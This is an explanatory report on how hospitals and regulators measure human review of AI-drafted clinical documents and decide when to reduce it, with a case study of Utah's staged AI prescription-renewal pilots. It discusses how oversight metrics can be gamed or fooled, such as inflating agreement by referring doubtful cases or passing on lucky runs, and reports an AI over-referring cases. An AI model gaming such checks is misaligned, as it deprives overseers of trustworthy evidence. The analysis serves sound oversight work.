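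Signing can also make an error more dangerous, because people who rely on a signed note will assume that a doctor has checked it. Sorin and Klang describe how the note becomes a source for later notes, referrals, billing codes and other AI tools. If it omits a patient's breathlessness, the next clinician may never learn that the patient mentioned it.

Even a weak check prevents some harm. At the hypothetical hospital, full review stops 20 serious errors a year and corrects about 180 lesser ones. It takes 1,200 hours, or 60 hours for each serious error. That is a lot of time, but a hospital would gladly spend it to prevent a fatal bleed. Review can work better than this. In the randomised trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists found clinically significant invented content in 6.5% of an AI system's responses. According to the paper, the cardiologists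 usually identified such content, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall with the system's help. The 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it would not include anything they missed.

Sign-off also makes a named person responsible for checking the draft and gives them the authority to reject it. Without sign-off, a patient who finds a mistake may have nobody to ask for a correction, and a doctor who distrusts a draft may have no clear right to stop its use.

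These are good reasons to keep sign-off, but they do not justify blaming the reviewer for every error that gets through. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyer who signed could have found the invented cases with a short search, so it was fair to hold him responsible. A doctor who overlooks one missing "possible" in a long letter has made a mistake that most reviewers would make. A hospital that has found its reviewers catch one error in three knows that most errors will get through, and it should accept responsibility for them in its policy and its contract with the vendor.

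## When the evidence justifies less review

The invented hospital spends 100 hours a month on review, and two-thirds of misreadings still get through, so it has good reason to ask whether it could review less. Where the law requires a human reader, as it does for machine translations in US healthcare, the hospital must keep one even if the tool has a good record. For other text, it has to find out how many drafts would reach patients with a serious error if nobody read them.

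### Why a fixed period is a poor test

The simplest plan is to review every draft for three months and cut back if nothing goes wrong. In that time, the hospital produces 3,000 drafts, while a clinic that writes 20 letters a month produces 60. If reviewers at both would have caught any serious error but found none, the hospital can be fairly confident that fewer than one draft in 1,000 has a serious error, but the clinic only that fewer than about one in 20 does.

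Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, describes a similar request from aviation. Every ten years, engineers strip out an aircraft's interior to inspect for corrosion. A customer reported that 2.5% of a fleet had passed the inspection without any findings, and wanted to know how likely an aircraft was to pass. Scholz suspects an airline hoped to delay or drop the costly inspections. In a fleet of 200, 2.5% is five aircraft, and five clean results are compatible with a corrosion risk as high as 45%.

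A minimum review period is a sensible addition to a minimum number of cases, because a missing follow-up scan may take months to harm anyone, illnesses change in winter, and new junior doctors write different notes. But it can't replace the minimum number of cases. Before the hospital stops reading a kind of draft, it needs to have reviewed enough drafts of that kind, all from an unchanged system, and found few enough serious errors.

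### The rule of three

Suppose a share *p* of drafts contains a serious error, and one draft's error makes another's no more likely. The chance that a single draft is clean is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* drafts in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that fewer than 0.1% of drafts contain a serious error, the hospital needs 3 / 0.001 = 3,000 clean drafts, or three months' work.

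*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) used the rule to warn surgeons about small studies. In a selection of well-known reports on keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations, no patient died or lost a limb because the surgeon injured a major blood vessel. The upper bound on that risk still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the study.

The bound is the highest error rate that fits the data reasonably well, not the most likely one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, discusses combining a count of zero with what people already know. This hospital's earlier tests suggest that 0.5% of drafts contain a serious error. That would be 15 in 3,000 drafts, and reviewers should find about five of them. If they find none, the hospital should check whether the tool has improved or the reviewers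 have stopped looking.

#### When some errors occur

Finding one serious error does not have to end the attempt to justify less review. The upper bound on the error rate is then the rate at which reviewers would find that many errors or fewer only 5% of the time. For rare errors, this means replacing the 3 in the rule of three with a larger number.

| Serious errors found | 95% upper bound | Drafts needed to show a rate below 0.1% | Months |
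|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / *n* | 3,000 | 3 |
| 1 | 4.7 / *n* | 4,750 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 6.3 / *n* | 6,300 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 7.8 / *n* | 7,800 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 10.5 / *n* | 10,500 | 10.5 |

Spreadsheets and statistical software can calculate the exact figure. In one of Scholz's examples, 12 errors in 1,600 cases give an observed error rate of 0.75% and an upper bound of 1.2%.

### Correcting for the errors reviewers miss

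All these figures assume that reviewers find every serious error. If they find only a share *c*, the errors they report represent a larger number, and the upper bound for a clean run becomes

3 / (*n* × *c*)

If reviewers catch one in three serious errors, the hospital needs 9,000 drafts without a reported one to show that the serious error rate is below 0.1%, which takes nine months instead of three.

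Leaving out this correction can make a bad tool look acceptable. In three months, the hospital's 3,000 drafts contain 15 serious errors, and its reviewers find five of them. The table above gives an upper bound of 10.5 / 3,000, or 0.35%, which is below the true rate of 0.5%. Dividing by the catch rate of one third raises the bound to 1.05%.

The corrected figure depends on several assumptions:

- Reviewers are as likely to catch the tool's real serious errors as the planted ones used to measure the catch rate.
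- Errors are independent. If a faulty template puts the same mistake into 50 letters, 3,000 drafts contain less information than they seem to.
- The drafts are a complete set, or a random sample, of the kind the hospital wants to stop reading.
- The tool, its prompt and the incoming notes stay the same.

The catch rate is also uncertain. If reviewers caught 20 of 60 planted errors, their true catch rate could be as low as 23%. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a framework for deciding how much freedom to give an AI system, which uses only the lower bound of reviewers' measured performance. At a 23% catch rate, the hospital would need about 13,000 drafts, or 13 months.

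Checking more carefully would be quicker. If experts catch nine serious errors in ten, about 3,300 clean drafts provide as much evidence as 9,000 at the ordinary catch rate. The usual check takes six minutes a draft, so expert checking also takes less staff time in total if each draft takes less than about 16 minutes. The experts could start with drafts from earlier months if the tool has not changed since then.

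At its present error rate of 0.5%, the hospital's tool will probably fail this test however long the hospital waits. A tool that passed would produce fewer than 12 serious errors a year with no review at all, whereas 40 a year now get past the reviewers. Reviewing all of the better tool's drafts would catch at most four of those 12 errors and take at least 300 hours for each one caught. A hospital might still think that worthwhile.

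### Why a high agreement rate proves little

Organisations may prefer the agreement rate because their software already records it. If reviewers change only the drafts in which they find an error, the agreement rate is 1 − *e* × *c*, where *e* is the draft error rate and *c* is the catch rate. Tools with very different error rates can therefore have the same agreement rate if reviewers catch different shares of their errors.

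| Drafts with an error | Errors reviewers catch | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 99% |
| 3% | One in three | 99% |
| 10% | One in ten | 99% |

Thresholds such as the 98% and 99% in Utah's staged review of AI prescription renewals are hard to interpret without a measured catch rate.

A rising agreement rate is also hard to interpret. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose giving an AI agent more independence in a skill when the share of its work that people correct is below a set limit and lower than it was three assessment periods earlier. A person must also authorise the change. But the correction rate would also fall if a reviewer read a little less carefully each month. Weber and Taneja, who work for the company Pheo, acknowledge this and recommend occasionally planting errors. They tested their system on scores from another model, so their results do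 not show whether the rule gives agents more independence in the right skills.

Reviewers also see the model's answer before forming their own, and if they accept a wrong answer, an agreement rate counts it as a success for the model. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of people labelling text with a model's help, warns that they may confirm a suggestion just because it is plausible. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Of the errors they made with AI assistance, 45.5% were due to automation bias, meaning that the clinicians accepted wrong advice from the tool.

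The third difficulty is that careful reviewers disagree. One doctor may rewrite a sentence that another would leave alone, which lowers the agreement rate even when the draft contains no error. When errors are rare, two reviewers can also appear to agree when they do not. Suppose two experts read 1,000 drafts and each flags five serious errors, but only two of these are the same. They agree on 99.4% of the drafts, but on only two of the eight that either flagged. Their kappa is 0.40. Kappa can also look low when one answer is much more common than the other, as Ye and colleagues point out, so the hospital should look at the eight drafts as well as the agreement rate and kappa.

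Replacing the reviewers with an AI judge that usually agrees with people does not solve the problem. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that high average agreement does not by itself control the risk of wrongly approving a whole set of outputs.

#### Better evidence

The most direct remedy is a blind second review of a random sample. In *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, the human checker first establishes the answer independently. For a discharge letter, the second reader would list the diagnoses, medicines and follow-up from the patient's record before opening the draft. This takes much longer than an ordinary review, so the hospital could do it only for a sample.

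When the second reader's list differs from the released letter, a senior clinician should decide which is right, without knowing which came from the tool. The hospital should count an error only after this decision. Otherwise it will blame the tool for some of the reader's mistakes and for differences of style.

The letters clinicians wrote during the silent trial are the human baseline. The experts should label these letters and the tool's drafts in random order, with nothing to show which is which.

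In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compare AI with people where no correct answer exists. In an Australian pilot, GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who score bids for government contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, the AI and its human partner were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two people. Lee and colleagues had set a limit of 5% and concluded that the new arrangement was no worse.

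The human figure is useful because it shows that some inconsistency is normal. But if the AI and its partner both misread the same clause, the comparison counts them as consistent. The sample is also small, so if 2.8% means about six bids in 200, the 95% upper bound is nearly 6%, above the limit.

### A criterion for reducing review

The hospital should write down its criterion before it sees the results, so that nobody can adjust the limits to fit them. Here is a possible criterion for one kind of letter.

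| Part of the criterion | What the hospital requires |
|---|---|
| Scope | One type of letter, from named wards, with the same model, prompt and template throughout |
| Serious errors | A 95% upper bound below 0.1% of drafts, corrected for the catch rate |
| All misreadings | No more than two percentage points above clinicians' unaided letters |
| Minimum count | 3,500 drafts of this type, divided by the catch rate, even if none has a reported serious error |
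| Looks at the data | No more than three, on dates fixed in advance |
| Decision | The medical director decides in writing and may refuse even if the tool passes |

The limits are choices about acceptable risk, and another hospital might choose differently. Serious errors need a separate limit because, under a single limit on all errors, a tool that wrote a few dangerous doses could still pass if it made few minor errors, such as misspelled street names.

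#### The same system, under the same conditions

*ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for AI that coordinates clinical tasks, recommends granting autonomy separately for each combination of task, version and hospital unit. Each new version therefore needs its own evidence. Lee and colleagues note that an outside company may update the model without the buyer having any control over it. A hospital that cannot freeze the version may never accumulate enough cases of any one version to reduce review.

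Srivastava adds that evidence from stricter review never applies to weaker review. When clinicians read every letter, 0.33% of the letters the hospital releases contain a serious error. That rate depends on both the tool and the reviewers. Without review, it would rise to 0.5%, so the limit has to apply to the tool's unedited drafts.

The share of unsafe outputs that reviewers stop also depends on volume. In Srivastava's invented example, 1% of an AI system's customer refunds are unsafe, and staff can check 600 refunds a day, catching 85% of the unsafe ones they check. In a pilot with 300 refunds a day, they check them all and stop 85% of the unsafe ones. At 1,644 a day, the same staff check little more than a third and stop only 31%. A successful pilot on one ward would likewise be weak evidence that the same reviewers could cope with the whole hospital.

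#### How an average hides a failing group

Suppose the hospital buys a better tool, and experts who miss nothing check ten months of its drafts.

| Letters from | Drafts checked | Serious errors | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine | 6,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.05% |
| Surgery | 3,500 | 0 | 0% | 0.09% |
| Children's ward | 500 | 3 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| All wards | 10,000 | 3 | 0.03% | 0.08% |

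The overall rate of serious errors in the drafts is within the 0.1% limit. But all three serious errors are in letters about children, where the rate is 20 times the average. Perhaps the tool misreads doses that depend on body weight. The hospital could reduce review in general medicine and surgery, but it should keep reading every letter from the children's ward.

Even if the tool made no mistakes on that ward, collecting 3,000 error-free drafts as evidence would take five years at 50 letters a month, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model by then. Pooling results with other hospitals could help, but only if their notes are similar. For rare kinds of letter where errors are dangerous, review will often have to continue because nobody can collect enough evidence to justify stopping it.

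A high average can hide harmful errors. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 16 Kenyan clinics in which an AI system's guidance followed local guidelines in 99% of cases. Yet the system gave harmful recommendations in 7.8% of patient visits, and clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 59% of those visits. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients, but a hospital that looked only at the 99% figure would not have known to check.

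Choosing which cases to count can also raise the average. In a second study that Sivanathan and colleagues describe, an autonomous primary care system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of the visits where the system was sufficiently confident, and in 87.0% of the rest. The higher figure could reasonably support releasing only the confident cases, but not releasing all of them.

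#### Testing several groups at once

The more groups a hospital tests, the more likely it is that one will pass by luck. With five types of letter, the hospital can correct for this by allowing each a 1% chance of passing wrongly instead of 5%. Each type then needs about 4,600 clean drafts instead of 3,000.

In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) use a more efficient correction to choose among many rules for releasing answers unread. One model answers questions about financial reports, a second scores each answer, and the first may try again if the score is too low. The rules differ in the score they require and the number of attempts they allow. Experts judge a preset number of the answers that these rules would release. For each rule, Cho and Sun calculate the chance of a result this good if the true error rate were exactly 5%, their limit. They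 approve the rule only if that chance is small enough after correcting for all the other rules tested.

As expert judgements accumulated, the share of answers the system could release unread rose from 2.5% to 24.2%, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules based on repeated high scores either exceeded the 5% error limit or released no more than 1.3% of answers. This is good evidence that expert judgements can justify less review. But people still had to handle three-quarters of the questions, and the error limit is guaranteed only if the system doesn't change and the experts are right. A 5% limit is also far too loose for serious errors in discharge letters, and a 0.1% limit would require many more judgements.

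#### The margin against human work

Comparing the tool's letters with clinicians' letters is practical for misreadings in general. If 5% of each kind contain a misreading, experts need to check about 1,500 of each to have an 80% chance of showing that the tool's rate is no more than two percentage points higher.

Serious errors are too rare to test by comparing the tool's error rate with that of clinicians. If both make serious errors in 0.5% of letters, showing that the tool is no more than 0.1 percentage points worse takes about 62,000 letters from each. A margin of half a percentage point would need only about 2,500 from each, but it would allow serious errors to double. The criterion therefore sets an absolute limit on serious errors. That limit may be stricter than clinicians achieve unaided, so the hospital could hold back a tool that is safer than its staff. The hospital should decide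 before the test how much better than clinicians the tool has to be.

#### Repeated looks at the data

A manager who checks the results every week and reduces review after the first good one will eventually act on a lucky run. Suppose the hospital restarts its count after every serious error and stops reviewing after 3,000 clean drafts in a row. A tool with a true serious-error rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing on its first 3,000 drafts, but about a 44% chance of passing at some point within a year. Even a tool with twice that error rate has about a 5% chance of passing within the year.

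The safest plan is to fix the number of drafts in advance and look at the results once. If the hospital wants to look more than once, it has to divide the 5% chance of error among the looks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which deals with a different kind of AI testing, gives a simple schedule that allots most of the risk to the early looks. For the hospital, it allows a 3.0% chance of error at the first look, 0.8% at the second and 0.3% at the third. The hospital would then need about 3,500 clean drafts at the first look, 4,900 at the second and 5,700 at the third, before correcting for the catch rate. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes related methods that remain valid however often someone looks and whenever they stop, which suit a hospital that wants a running display.

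#### A named person

The hospital should name in advance the person who decides whether the figures are good enough. It should not be the vendor or the manager whose budget benefits from the saved hours. The medical director can consider facts that the statistics leave out, such as a planned change to the notes or a near miss on another ward. Weber and Taneja require a recorded human decision to reduce supervision but let the software restore it automatically. This is sensible because a mistaken reduction can hurt someone, which is worse than the time wasted by an unnecessary return to full review.

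### Temporary or permanent review

People who accept this arithmetic may still disagree about whether human review should ever end. Some think AI can prove reliable enough to work without it, some want a person to sign every output permanently, and others would replace weak human review with better automated checks.

#### Independence earned in stages

Zabolotnii and colleagues argue that a clinical AI system should start by only raising alerts, then make recommendations that people review, and finally act by itself in a few well-defined cases under continued supervision. Each step requires evidence from the one before. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly says that approval requirements for AI agents can loosen as the agents prove reliable. Practitioners seem to expect this too. One interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026)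 described starting with full human control in the energy industry and then working out how to "incrementally release the human".

This approach gives organisations a reason to measure errors, and it saves review time where the evidence is strongest. Its weakness is that "proven" has no fixed standard. Zabolotnii and colleagues list many measures of trust but set no thresholds, so a hospital could claim to follow their scheme after a single month without reported errors. Commercial pressure also favours less review, since vendors and managers gain from each reduction. The approach therefore depends on the criterion used, and for the rarest and most dangerous documents, a strict criterion may never allow the last step.

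#### A permanent human signature

Supporters of permanent sign-off care about accuracy, but they also want human accountability, which better test results would not provide. In their view, a person whose asylum claim fails, or whose treatment stops, should be able to ask another person for the reasons. One participant in the interview study works on defence surveillance, where national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions whatever the technology can do.

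The argument is strongest when the output is itself a decision about someone's rights, and weaker when it is a summary that a professional will check against other information. It also depends on the person who signs having made a judgement, which is doubtful when reviewers miss most errors.

A hospital can also assign responsibility without having someone read every draft. The medical director could answer for the tool's performance, and each letter could name a person who will correct errors. Patients would still lose something, because anyone harmed by an unread letter would be complaining about a policy instead of one doctor's judgement. Many might accept that for routine letters with very low error rates if corrections were quick. The same arrangement would be much harder to defend for a decision to refuse asylum.

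#### Better automated checks

The case for automation starts with how few errors human reviewers catch. If clinicians find one error in three, software that finds half would be an improvement, and it does not get tired. Plans that overestimate reviewers can also badly underestimate how much review is needed. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of when AI agents are reliable enough to deploy, calculated how much work people would have to review to reach a required level of reliability. When the assumed success rate of human review fell from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases sent to people rose by 23 percentage points to 76%. At 80%, 311 of the 496 deployment plans sent every case to a person.

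*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested how far a tool's features can reduce review, using models from four families on six kinds of document work in financial services. When the tool gave no indication of its confidence, reviewers had no basis for choosing what to check, so they had to check all its output. When it cited its sources and stated its confidence, they had to check only 49% of the output, and the remaining errors stayed within the set tolerance in 17 of 20 configurations.

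Ahuja then had the tool verify its own answers. This took 2.3 times as long as the plain version, lowered the share sent for review only to 44%, and was the only setup whose errors exceeded the tolerance. A tool that checks itself may well repeat its misreading. A separate AI judge can miss omissions, as Fox and colleagues found, and Ye and colleagues warn that such judges can also favour longer answers and their own output.

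None of this justifies keeping a human check that works worse than software. The hospital should give its clinicians and the software the same planted errors and compare the results. If clinicians caught 20 of 60 errors and the software caught 40, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance. Srivastava calculates that to show it catches at least 95% of such errors, the software would have to find all of 59 planted errors, or miss no more than one of 93. The hospital would also have to run the software on correct drafts to count its false alarms. It could then assign each kind of error to whichever checker catches more of it.

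## Utah's staged review of AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether AI can renew prescriptions with progressively less review by physicians. Under its plan, physicians first review renewals before they are released, then review them afterward, and finally review only a monthly sample. For one of the companies involved, moving to the next stage also depends on how often physicians agree with the AI.

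Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive a rule for a company if the regulator responsible for the rule agrees. In October 2025 it signed a waiver agreement with Doctronic, which runs an AI health assistant and sells video visits with doctors. The agreement, published as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, lets Doctronic's AI renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances, which include opioids.

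The patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed medicines, and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in health. It then approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. In the later phases, a misreading could therefore lead directly to a wrong prescription.

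### Doctronic's three phases

| Phase | Patients | Review by physicians | What the company measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | Share of requests the AI approves, agreement with physicians, technical success |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
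| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

The schedule calls these measures benchmarks but sets no pass mark for any. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that a company that misses a benchmark cannot advance. Without pass marks, nobody outside the office can tell what would count as a miss. The office must approve the move to phase two, so it can refuse, but it can also decide what is good enough after seeing the results.

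Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study. Choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months, so the study was weak evidence for this use.

#### Two conflicts between the sources

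Published accounts disagree about when phase one ends. The signed agreement sets the limit at 250 patients, but Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that physicians would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class. The state has since changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the pilot was originally to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but each group of medicines now advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group. This differs from the agreement's limit of 250 patients because one patient may renew several prescriptions.

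Requiring 250 cases for each drug group is an improvement, because under the old rule the first 250 cases could have been mostly blood pressure tablets, with hardly any blood thinners. The agreement sorts its drugs into at least nine classes, and if these are the groups, phase one now requires at least 2,250 prescriptions. But grouping can still obscure differences between drugs. For example, the class for inflammation and pain includes both ibuprofen and prednisone, a steroid that can cause serious harm in long-term use.

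The sources also conflict on phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company will check a 10% sample in that phase, but the signed agreement requires physicians to review every decision. The state's list of changes to the contract does not mention this requirement, so the written terms still call for full review. The 10% figure may come from phase three. If physicians would dispute 2% of the AI's decisions, reviewing all 1,000 cases would find about 20 disputes, while reviewing a 10% sample would find only about two.

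### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, all from phase one. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The table shows the published percentages as outcomes per 100 requests.

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | about 66 |
| First physician wanted more information, but a second accepted the renewal | about 4 |
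| Neither physician accepted the renewal | about 2 |
| AI passed the case on and the physician agreed that it needed more information | about 19 |
| AI passed the case on and the physician thought this overcautious | about 9 |

The first physician therefore agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of two physicians agreed with 97%. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a favourable commentary, reports only the 97% figure.

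The 91% is the better measure of agreement, because the second physician looked only at recommendations the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If two physicians each approved 91% of renewals and their doubts were unrelated, at least one would approve 99% of the renewals, but both would approve only 83%. To use second opinions fairly, Doctronic would also have to get them on a random sample of the renewals the first physician accepted.

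There is a reasonable case for the higher figure. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the disputed 9% the first physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The second physician usually thought the request unnecessary. Physicians differ in how much they want to know before renewing a drug, so many of the disputes were probably differences in caution and not mistakes by the AI. But this supports having someone independent judge each dispute, not counting every split decision in the AI's favour.

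In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, Utah officials said that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The rate of agreement between reviewers would be a useful human baseline if pairs of physicians had separately reviewed the same random cases. If it comes from the second opinions in the table, it is of little use, because those covered only disputed cases.

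#### Who supplied the data

Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. They may have been conscientious, but their employer needs high agreement to move to the next phase. They also saw the AI's recommendation before giving their own view, which tends to make reviewers miss errors. Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has started an independent review and notes that the sample was small. If the physicians had reviewed 200 recommended renewals and rejected six, the 97% agreement would be compatible with a true rejection rate of nearly 6%.

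In an earlier update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that after about three months neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk in each disputed case as no higher than "minor-to-moderate". These results are reassuring about the AI and its reviewers together, but they cannot show how the AI would perform without reviewers, because a physician had to authorise every prescription. The office also said it did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

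#### When the AI is too cautious

Physicians thought that 31% of the cases the AI referred to a physician did not need one. Unnecessary referrals are less dangerous than wrong renewals, but they can delay a medicine that someone needs. They also cost Doctronic money because, according to Medical Economics, the company offers a free video visit to patients the AI does not clear.

The state called this caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The AI would then decide harder cases that it now passes on, so the count of reviewed prescriptions should start again.

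### Information that the AI and the physician both lack

The published agreement rates measure whether a renewal looked appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. If the patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the AI and the physician could agree on a renewal that was wrong.

This gap matters because the pilot did not require access to the patient's medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what dispensing records leave out, including laboratory results, blood pressure readings, documented allergies and hospital discharge summaries. For example, a hospital may have stopped a drug last month while the old prescription still looks active in Surescripts.

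The office considered requiring either the record or a free video visit before the AI could renew a prescription. It recommended a weaker rule, under which Doctronic must offer both and note the reason if a patient declines. Its best argument is that ordinary renewals are often based on no more information. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little individual review, and Utah's pharmacists can already give emergency refills from their own dispensing records. By one estimate, about 22% of Utah's adults have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could exclude many of them.

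Comparing the AI with what patients get now is fair, but the office concedes that precise data on how carefully doctors review renewals are limited. It also admits that changes in a patient's health matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers.

Two of its other arguments are weaker. The office says a full record would add little because the drug list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet in the same memo, it proposes requiring current laboratory results for three drugs that prevent clots and a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. It also names kidney tests as relevant to metformin, which is on the list. The office's other argument is that physicians review every renewal in phase one, but that safeguard ends in phase two, when a missing record would matter more.

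The memo also proposed requiring the AI to ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned operations before renewing a drug that prevents clots. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The office wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and has since done so.

### Legion's pass marks

Legion Health, a psychiatry clinic, has a narrower agreement with numerical limits. Its AI renews drugs such as common antidepressants for stable patients, and must pass a case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy. According to a fact sheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a physician reviews the first 250 requests before release, and the AI and physician must agree on more than 98% of them. Physicians review the next 1,000 after release, and the required agreement rises to more than 99%. Monthly reviews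 of random samples follow.

More than 98% of 250 means at least 246 agreements, so Legion can have at most four disagreements. If physicians would in the long run dispute a share *p* of the AI's decisions, and the cases are independent, the chance of passing is the sum of

C(250, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

for *k* = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* cases they dispute. The second test allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000, and the same method applies.

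| Long-run disagreement rate | Passes the first test | Passes the second test | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% | 41% |
| 2% | 44% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 3% | 13% | almost never | almost never |

The first test would pass many systems that fall short of its standard of more than 98% agreement. An AI with a true disagreement rate of 2% falls short, but it has a 44% chance of passing. Under the upper bound described in the earlier discussion of error rates, four disagreements in 250 are compatible with a true rate as high as about 3.6%, or one decision in 28. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 2%, Legion could have no more than one disagreement in 250.

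The second test is much stricter. Nine disagreements give an upper bound of about 1.6%, and an AI needs a true disagreement rate of around 0.5% to pass fairly reliably. Together, the two tests would stop nearly every system with a 2% rate.

But the second test happens after the prescriptions have gone out. If physicians disagreed with 2% of the 1,000 decisions, they would dispute about 20, and any renewals among them would already have reached a pharmacy. The state could reduce the harm by stopping the test at the tenth disagreement, when the company can no longer pass. At a 2% rate, that would happen after about 500 requests on average.

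#### What counts as a disagreement

These calculations count disagreements, not errors. If Legion's physicians noticed only one wrong decision in three, as in the experiment with AI-drafted messages to patients, and every dispute were a real error, the upper bound on errors would be about 11% after the first test and nearly 5% after the second. Physicians may notice more when deciding on a single renewal, and some of their objections will be matters of taste. Without planted errors, nobody can tell how far such objections offset the errors physicians miss.

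The result also depends on which decisions the state counts. Doctronic would have about 22 disagreements in 250 at its 91% agreement rate and seven or eight at its 97% rate, so it would fail Legion's first test either way. If the state also counted the cases that Doctronic's AI passed on unnecessarily, its overall agreement would be about 85%. The comparison is a little unfair to Doctronic, which covers nearly 200 drugs for many conditions, but it shows how much a pass mark can matter.

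A company that counted only approved renewals could raise its agreement rate by having the AI refer every doubtful case to a human. That would be safe but not very useful, so the state should consider the agreement rate together with the share of cases referred.

An agreement rate also counts a missed sign of suicidal thoughts the same as a request for one more blood test. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes a rule for newer pilots that separates the two. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. A company can apply to move to the next stage only if, "across hundreds of cases", agreement is at least 95% and the AI misses no "hard stops", the conditions that require it to hand over a case.

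The separate limit on dangerous errors is a clear improvement, although 95% is a looser threshold than Legion's. A record of no missed hard stops is stronger evidence the more patients had one. If only 20 of 300 patients did, the AI could catch all 20 and still have a true miss rate of about one in seven.

### The medical board's demand

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. They wrote that the board had learned of the agreement only once the system was live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that a clinician must reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and effectiveness of a drug at each renewal, because patients may otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

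The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a physician was reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the pilot already met the standard of care. It also said that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that the board's role was advisory, and it invited the board to review the data with officials.

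This was a good answer to the demand for an immediate halt, since the AI could not yet issue a prescription by itself. It did not fully answer the board's objection, which was about whether a renewal needs a clinician's judgement at all. The plan is to remove that judgement from most renewals in phase three. The safety of review in phase one also depends on how careful the reviewers are, which the state has not measured. The board described how physicians should handle renewals, but the state's memo suggests that many do less.

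The American College of Physicians (2026) raised similar concerns in a June letter to the board, urging strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if its errors injured patients. Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to a tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. The Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

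#### The name on the prescription

The state says a licensed physician's name is on every renewal so that someone is accountable for it. The signed agreement weakens this assurance, because under it the licensing division will not take action for unprofessional conduct against a physician who relies on the AI solely by being the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. In the later phases, that physician may never have looked at the case.

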